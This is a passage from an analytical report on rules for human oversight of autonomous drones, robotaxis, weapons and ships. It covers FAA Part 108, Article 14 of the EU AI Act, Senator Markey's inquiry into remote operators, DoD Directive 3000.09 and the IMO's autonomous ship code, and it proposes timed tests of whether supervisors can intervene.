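Part 108 would set no fixed number of drones per coordinator. According to Nilsson's summary of the proposal, *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), operators must not assign coordinators more aircraft than they can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions". Permits would also have caps, such as 100 aircraft for package delivery and 25 for "civic interest" work, which includes disaster response. But these caps apply to the whole permit, so they would not stop a fire service from assigning all 25 to one person. The FAA would decide case by case on proposals to fly several drones.

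The words "and emergency" are the best part of this rule because they rule out staffing for the average day, which is what left Waymo's cars waiting during the San Francisco blackout. Their effect depends on which emergency the FAA means. In the earlier fan-out example, one person can manage 11 drones that each need 1 minute of attention after 10 minutes without it. If one drone develops a fault that takes 4 minutes to handle, the number falls to 8. If fog means that every drone needs attention after 2 minutes, it falls to 3. An operator who plans for a single failure could therefore declare 8 drones safe in good faith and then lose track of most of them in fog.

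Pilot Institute says manufacturers would have to publish a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in their manuals. Manufacturers know their own drones best, but a high ratio makes a drone cheaper to run and easier to sell, so the FAA should ask for the test that supports each ratio.

The training requirement is also weak. Coordinators would need five hours of recent experience and would have to log five more every 12 months. If a serious fault occurs once in 100 flight hours, about 95 percent of new coordinators would finish their first five hours without seeing one. DroneXL (2025) reports Pilot Institute's comparison with airline dispatchers, who need a certificate and 200 hours of training. Pilot Institute sells drone courses, so it would gain from a stricter rule. Dispatchers plan flights that have pilots on board, but a drone has no pilot to make up for what its coordinator doesn't know,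 which if anything strengthens the case for more training. Hours are still a poor measure of that training, because two hours of simulated failures would probably teach a coordinator more than 200 hours of uneventful deliveries.

The proposal would limit staff to 14 hours of work a day and 50 a week, and require 10 hours of continuous rest in every 24. These rules address tiredness, but not Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance.

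### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 describes the supervisor's powers in more detail than either drone rule. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

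- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

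The last item on the list is well drafted because it requires a safe state, not only a stop button. A button that cuts a drone's motors over a crowd would not meet that requirement. Designers have to work out what the safe state is, which may be a hover, a landing or a flight home, depending on the battery.

Article 14's duty on automation bias is weaker. It requires supervisors to stay aware of the problem, but awareness is little use to people who have no evidence besides the system's own output, such as the Patriot crew in 2003. The article would do more if it also required an independent source of information wherever one is feasible.

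Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit and no ratio of people to machines, but it does specify a number of people in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, for instance by matching faces in camera footage, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which puts both of them in the loop. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. The rest of Article 14 is compatible with supervision either in or on the loop, since an operator who can override the system in time need not approve each action first.

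None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for systems used in listed sensitive areas and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The delay matters less for drones and cars, because Article 14 does not bind them directly. Article 2 of the Act excludes products covered by certain sector laws from most of its requirements. These products include civil drones, motor vehicles and equipment on board ships, though not whole vessels. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI under those sector laws. Drone makers therefore have to look to aviation law. The EU's 2019 drone regulation defines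 an "autonomous operation" as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "autonomous" and amounts to having the human out of the loop.

The exclusion may not cover all the software used in a river search. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritize their dispatch. A program that recommends where to send the boat could therefore fall under Article 14 from December 2027, while the drone that found the victim would not. Developers who put both functions into one ground station will need legal advice on which parts of it Article 14 covers.

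The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Remote staff for robotaxis

The United States has no federal standard for the people who advise driverless cars. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published in March, shows how much practice varies among the companies.

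All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Only Waymo uses staff overseas, and it requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than a US one. Motional was the only other company with any staff who lacked a US licence, and those few could not get one because of a physical disability.

The companies also reported different delays between car and helper.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
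|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US staff), 250 ms (overseas) | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

These figures are the companies' own estimates, and nobody enforces them as limits. The senator's office argues that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but that research concerns people who steer, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for advice. Since most of the delay comes from the person rather than the link, a more useful figure would be the longest time from question to answer, including time in the queue, on the worst day of the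 year.

Several companies said that a car that cannot reach its helper in time will move to a safe condition, usually by pulling over. The office points out that this assumes the car can do so without help, when it may have requested help because it could not determine where to go.

Every company also said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts this because a Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The office asks whether the agent lacked a US licence or saw old images over a slow connection. Neither is likely, because the NTSB placed the agent in Michigan, while the Waymo staff without US licences are overseas, and the typical delay for US staff is 150 milliseconds. A licence requirement and a cap on delay may both be sensible, but they probably would not have stopped the car from passing the bus.

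California requires more of companies that operate autonomous cars than the federal government does. A state law gives them until July 2026 to provide a hotline that answers calls within 30 seconds. The law also lets emergency officials declare an area off limits, after which a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

### Weapons and ships

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so the phrase gives little guidance on its own.

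Other parts of the directive are more concrete. The operator's display must be readily understandable to trained people, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must also keep its attacks within a time and area that match the operator's intentions or, if it can't, stop or request further input. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can halt an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. This definition ties the power to intervene to the time available, which neither Part 107 nor Article 14 does.

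But the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be of that kind. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt. The exemption is understandable, since such weapons are defensive and have existed for decades. However, it also means that the weapons that give operators the least time to stop a mistake, as the Patriot crew found, do not get the extra review.

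The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. Under its 2025 timetable, it would adopt a voluntary version in May 2026, and a mandatory one would take effect in 2032. A working group agreed in 2023 on the code's main principle, that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary.

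"When necessary" could be a demanding standard. A large ship may need several minutes to stop, so the master's command has to arrive long before the danger is close. A master ashore who loses the satellite link for ten minutes is still legally responsible but cannot control the ship, so the ship's fallback matters more during that time than the master's qualifications.

### Testing the power to intervene

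Regulators could set a fixed limit or a performance standard. A fixed limit is easy to enforce because an inspector can count the drones and the pilots. But Part 107's limit of one drone per pilot forbids a well-run search with three drones, and a pilot can comply with it while flying one drone badly. A performance standard such as Part 108's has the right aim, but someone then has to determine whether a coordinator can manage 12 drones in an emergency.

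The FAA could test whether a coordinator can intervene in time. An applicant would state the intervention window for each important decision, and inspectors would then simulate problems, such as fog around four drones at once, and time the coordinator's responses. An application for 12 drones would fail if the coordinator reached only two of the four in time, unless the other two had a safe fallback. A small fire service may not be able to afford such a test for each type of mission, so manufacturers could run standard tests and publish the results beside their drone-to-coordinator ratios. The tests would still not cover problems that nobody had anticipated.

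Regulators also need to check the results of pre-approval tests against what happens in service. Part 108 would require operators to report unplanned landings, losses of control and failures of data services, which would show inspectors where supervision is failing. For robotaxis, regulators would need to know how often cars request remote help, how long they wait for an answer and how often the answer is wrong. All seven companies withheld the first of these figures from Senator Markey.

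California requires companies to answer their hotline within 30 seconds, an understandable response to dispatchers' long waits during the blackout. Compliance with this limit is easier to check than with terms such as "appropriate" or "when necessary". But the rule measures only how quickly someone answers, so a company could meet it even if that person could not move a car blocking a fire engine.
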